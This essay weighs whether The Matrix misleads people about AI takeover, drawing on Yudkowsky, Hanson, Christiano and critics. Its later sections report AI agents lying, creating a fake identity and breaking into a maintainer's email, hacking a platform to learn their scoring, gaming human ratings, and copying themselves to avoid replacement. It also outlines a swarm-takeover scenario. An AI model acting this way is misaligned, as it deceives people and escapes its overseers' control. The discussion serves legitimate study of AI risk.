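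Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a plot of this kind in his November 2000 post *Re: Matrix*. He suggested that a sequel should drop the idea that the machines use humans as batteries and make the Matrix "a deranged interpretation of some Asimov Law about preserving human civilization". Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have built-in laws that require them to protect people. In Yudkowsky's version, the machines don't need energy from the pods, and they keep running a copy of 1999 because that is the civilisation they were told to preserve.

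AI safety writers have used similar examples seriously. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) programmed to maximise human happiness might rewire our brains so that we were happiest "sitting quietly in jars". Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories are incoherent. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this plan, so he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing it. He adds that the machine would know its reasoning can go wrong, yet the story works only if the machine doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the jars came from a design error. Loosemore thinks a truly intelligent system would notice the contradiction and repair itself.

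The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Suppose the designers define happiness as a certain reading from a brain sensor. A superintelligence could correctly predict that the jars would horrify them, but this gives it no reason to change its plan unless its goals include doing what they meant. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes. He wrote that people imagine an AI reviewing its own code and correcting its programmers' mistakes, but the AI would have to judge the code by goals that the code had given it.

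This answers Loosemore's charge of contradiction, since a machine can recognise that its beliefs might be false without doubting its goals. But it does not show that designers could not give a machine better goals. Loosemore proposes separate code to check the machine's plans against its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains, and Loosemore asks why it would do that without consulting them first. A strict rule to ask first would forbid this, but the designers would still have to specify what counts as asking and stop the machine from manipulating the answer.

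Asking people already in a simulation whether they want to stay would be a weak safeguard, because their answer can depend on how bad the alternative is. Most of de Brigard's students wanted to stay when the alternative was prison. Machines that had let the outside world fall into ruin could therefore truthfully report that their captives preferred not to leave.

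## Whether the film misleads people about AI takeover

The idea of a machine that confines people for their own good comes from attempts to fix the film's plot. In the film, the machines are enemies who have won a war. Nine days after its release, members of the Extropians mailing list were arguing about whether such enemies were worth discussing.

Hanson (1999), in *Matrix Shmatrix*, called the film an engrossing cartoon but "hardly a fruitful basis for thinking about the future". He objected that its AIs chase people around a virtual world when they could delete the relevant files, and that they run the whole Earth but cannot find the one human city on it. He also found them too stupid to outguess "spunky humans", a few of whom can hack the machines' operating system better than the machines can.

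Yudkowsky answered within the hour. He later became known for warning that AI could kill everyone, but in 1999 he was hopeful about it and called AIs "Our Future Pals". In *Re: Matrix Shmatrix* he joked that nobody had heard him complain about the "black eye" the film gave AIs, which suggests he minded. He thought a sequel could explain the plot holes by making the film's AIs insane and introducing a sane one as a hero.

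Other members wanted to use the film to reach outsiders. One of them, Bailey, called it a "conversational portal" to ideas he would otherwise have had no chance to raise. Jason Spencer agreed that it would probably help "people like us". He also answered Hanson's point about deleting files by suggesting that a simulation of the whole world might be so complex that even its operators would find it easier to go in and chase people. Three days later Hanson replied again, quoting many of the film's defenders, but he did not change his mind. He had nothing against escapist fantasy, but he still saw nothing in the film for the list to discuss, and he did not see how mentioning it would help him talk to anyone else.

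### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky came to hold a view similar to Hanson's. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He complains that people use the films as precedents, even though they don't believe them to be true. They ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war had happened on another planet. He had caught himself making the same mistake when someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the man was crippled, then remembered that the character was fictional.

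Yudkowsky begins by pointing out that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist or screenwriter has to choose one and fill in the details. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar. Nobody could enjoy such a story, so real ones present a single course of events with no indication of how likely any of it is.

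Each detail also makes the whole less probable. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. He treats the idea that AIs will put us in capsules as a 100-bit proposition, which starts with odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, like a guess at the results of 100 coin tosses. With 98 bits of evidence, the odds rise to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Seven more bits multiply them by 128, to 32 to 1, or about 97%. So 98 of the 105 bits are needed just to make the claim worth considering. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* treats the claim as worth considering without that evidence. The film cannot supply it, because the Wachowskis had no need to choose a likely future.

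Yudkowsky's 100 is an illustration, and a broader claim such as "AIs take control of humanity" would need far less evidence because it leaves out the pods, the power supply and the simulated 1999. Suppose the film adds ten such details to the broad claim, each with an even chance of being right. The film's version is then 1/1,024 as probable as takeover in general, so proving it impossible would lower the probability of takeover by less than a thousandth of its value. Hanson's objections and the failed battery arithmetic are therefore good reasons to reject the plot but almost no reason to think that AI is safe.

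Yudkowsky also objects that the film brings to mind robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle. People then ask who will win and who should, and are less likely to ask what kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on how people build it.

He also draws on Bostrom, who in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival described a "good-story bias", the tendency to think a future likely because it would make a good story. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity went extinct without warning and nothing replaced it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but few people would pay to watch it.

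Yudkowsky's argument applies to people who use the film to predict the future. The film can still serve as a thought experiment, because whether Cypher is right to prefer the simulation does not depend on how likely machines are to keep people in pods.

### The film beside current accounts

Because of good-story bias, we should expect a film about AI takeover to show people surviving too long and having too good a chance of winning. We can compare the film with recent warnings from AI researchers.

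In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", as humans do now, and that nobody can stop them. He thinks the odds of this are roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. The world of *The Matrix* fits his definition well, though the details fit less well.

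In the film, the machines want energy and Agent Smith is disgusted by people. *The Animatrix* also gives the machines a grievance against humans. Christiano's explanation of AI takeover starts with training. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. A model can get a high rating by helping, or by appearing to help when the rater can't tell the difference. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's warning that models are learning to game the grading.

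Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, created a second identity to pose as a user and support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, their main motive seems to have been to learn how their test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both cases can be explained without hatred of people or a history of mistreatment.

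The need for energy also gives the film's machines a reason to keep billions of people alive. Current accounts of AI takeover give machines no such reason. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky co-wrote, concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Christiano is less sure. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable, but he thinks humanity might survive without control over its future. A machine might also keep people alive because its goals concern them, as in Yudkowsky's idea for a sequel, and not because it needed them as a resource.

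The struggle in the film has lasted for decades. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a much faster scenario that Christiano described on a podcast. A swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government. Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain, but thinks this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months.

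Of Hanson's 1999 complaints, the one about "spunky humans" has held up best. In the film, a small crew in one hovercraft can rescue its captain from the machines' agents, and Neo can rewrite the machines' software. Christiano compares a person trying to stop the AIs after a takeover to you or me trying to stop the US military. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says there is a reasonable chance that within a year developers will build systems that humans would have "very little chance" of competing with or controlling. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who shared the Toronto stage with him, compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

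On three of these four points, the film errs in the direction Bostrom predicted. A viewer who took it literally would expect most people to survive, the war to last for generations, and a hero to have a chance of winning it. That viewer would be too hopeful about life after a takeover, although critics more often worry that films make people too afraid. The film also wrongly places hope in resistance after a takeover. Neo begins his fight long after humanity has lost, whereas Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms before anyone builds a system they cannot stop.

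Yudkowsky's warning about detail applies to Christiano's scenario too. The swarm, the seized company and the fallen government are one path to takeover among many, so that path must be less likely than takeover in general. But Christiano also gave odds, which a film does not. He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

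### Starting from a film anyway

The fullest defences of film comparisons concern *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug (2022) argues that stories about rogue AI are plausible for the same reasons as the real concern: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. skluug argues that researchers confuse listeners when they insist that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describe machines killing everyone. skluug also thinks that denying the resemblance is dishonest if the real motive is to avoid sounding silly.

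In *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias imagines a safety researcher at a party who explains the job and is asked, "Like the Terminator?" The researcher answers "Basically!", dismisses the androids with shotguns, and says the relevant part is that a system built to defend a country against threats decides that humanity is the threat. Yglesias points out that most people will never read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but many have already seen *The Terminator*.

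This answers the objection about using fiction as evidence, because the researcher uses the film only to identify a claim and then has to argue for it. It answers the objection about framing less well, because a listener may agree that androids are irrelevant and still picture a war between two armies.

skluug's two premises carry over to *The Matrix*, whose machines are more powerful than people and do not share their goals. The motive is harder to use. skluug points out that Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to it, which is close to what researchers fear, and suspects that critics who complain of AIs that hate humanity are thinking of *The Matrix* and Smith's speech. That is a little unfair to the film, because the hatred is Smith's own, and the machines as a whole keep people for a practical purpose. But the practical purpose is the battery scheme, so anyone who corrects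 the impression left by Smith has to correct the physics next.

*The Matrix* is also less useful for discussing what to do about AI takeover. Yglesias likes the second *Terminator* film because its heroes try to prevent Skynet from existing, and the third because it shows that they only delayed it. He concludes that destroying one laboratory will not help while rival armed forces want the same technology, so somebody has to work out how to build a safe system. *The Matrix* offers nothing similar, since Morpheus covers the creation of AI in a few sentences. Most of the film is about a simulated world, so someone who mentions it to start a conversation about AI may end up discussing whether the physical world is real.

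One advantage of *The Matrix* is that it comes closer than *The Terminator* to what Christiano means by takeover. Its machines decide what happens to almost everyone, and almost nobody knows it, whereas the human resistance in *The Terminator* is strong enough that Skynet has to send an assassin back in time. A person who wanted to explain loss of control, rather than robot attacks, could reasonably start with *The Matrix*.

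### Whether the fear comes from fiction

Some critics think the idea of AI takeover draws too heavily on stories. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, write that for the "doomsayers", AI enslavement "looks like the Matrix", while reformers point to contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. They would not dismiss the Hollywood scenarios outright, but they fear these distract from present harms such as biased policing and hiring.

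The comparison with the film is inaccurate. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction, and Christiano expects people to lose control and perhaps die, but neither expects machines to enslave people. The argument about distraction does not depend on the film, and it is somewhat persuasive whenever a government has limited time for AI. But Schneier and Sanders also describe takeover as a far-future risk, which is badly out of date given that Christiano is worried about the next six to twelve months.

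Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* goes further and treats accounts of AIs that want to survive as stories or marketing. Its author checked two popular examples against the transcripts. In one, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA and told him it had a vision impairment. The researchers had instructed it to hire someone and given it an account and a false name. In the other, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid replacement, after researchers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost".

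Hinton, who had told an audience the story about the server, replied to the author that an AI does not need a built-in wish to survive. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do what people asked. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers this an old and mistaken assumption about intelligence, since a person sent to fetch coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources first. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body to maintain.

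The transcripts are a good reason to distrust those two anecdotes. Di Paolo's point counts more against a character like Smith, who has moods and wants to escape, than against Christiano's worry about systems that pursue a score. The agent that deceived the software maintainer did not have to care about its own existence to do so. Mitchell herself told Quanta Magazine that AIs with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

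The science fiction writer Ted Chiang explains the fear differently. According to Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Chiang thinks people who expect AI to turn on us are attributing to it the growth-at-all-costs values of Silicon Valley start-ups. He may be right about where the fear comes from, but the fear could still be correct, and companies that hold those values are training the systems.

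### Effects on viewers and on models

Both the critics and the defenders assume that films change what people believe about AI, but there is little direct evidence that they do. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky's experience shows that people remember such films, but he also observes that viewers of *The Terminator* and its sequel did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the machines' attack in the second film. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win support for tracking asteroids. But people had also seen news of a real comet hitting Jupiter, so it is hard to say how much the films contributed.

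An experiment could test whether *The Matrix* misleads people about AI takeover. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people's views on AI before and after they read a packet about chatbots or recommendation systems, to see whether describing the systems in human terms changed their answers. A similar study could show *The Matrix* to half its participants and an action film without AI to the rest, then survey them again some months later. Until someone runs one, the case that the film misleads the public rests on what the film contains and on anecdotes about conversations.

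Better evidence exists that writing about hostile AI affects AI models, which learn from text that includes a lot of science fiction. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, quotes an Anthropic report that in unfamiliar ethical situations Claude can treat a prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fall back on what its training data suggests an AI would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect by training small models from scratch and asking them to choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as one that would help them avoid shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised this to 51%, though only on questions that resembled the documents. These included science fiction passages and film plots, but also news articles and research papers,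 so the result does not show the effect of fiction alone. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. After the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on the extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.
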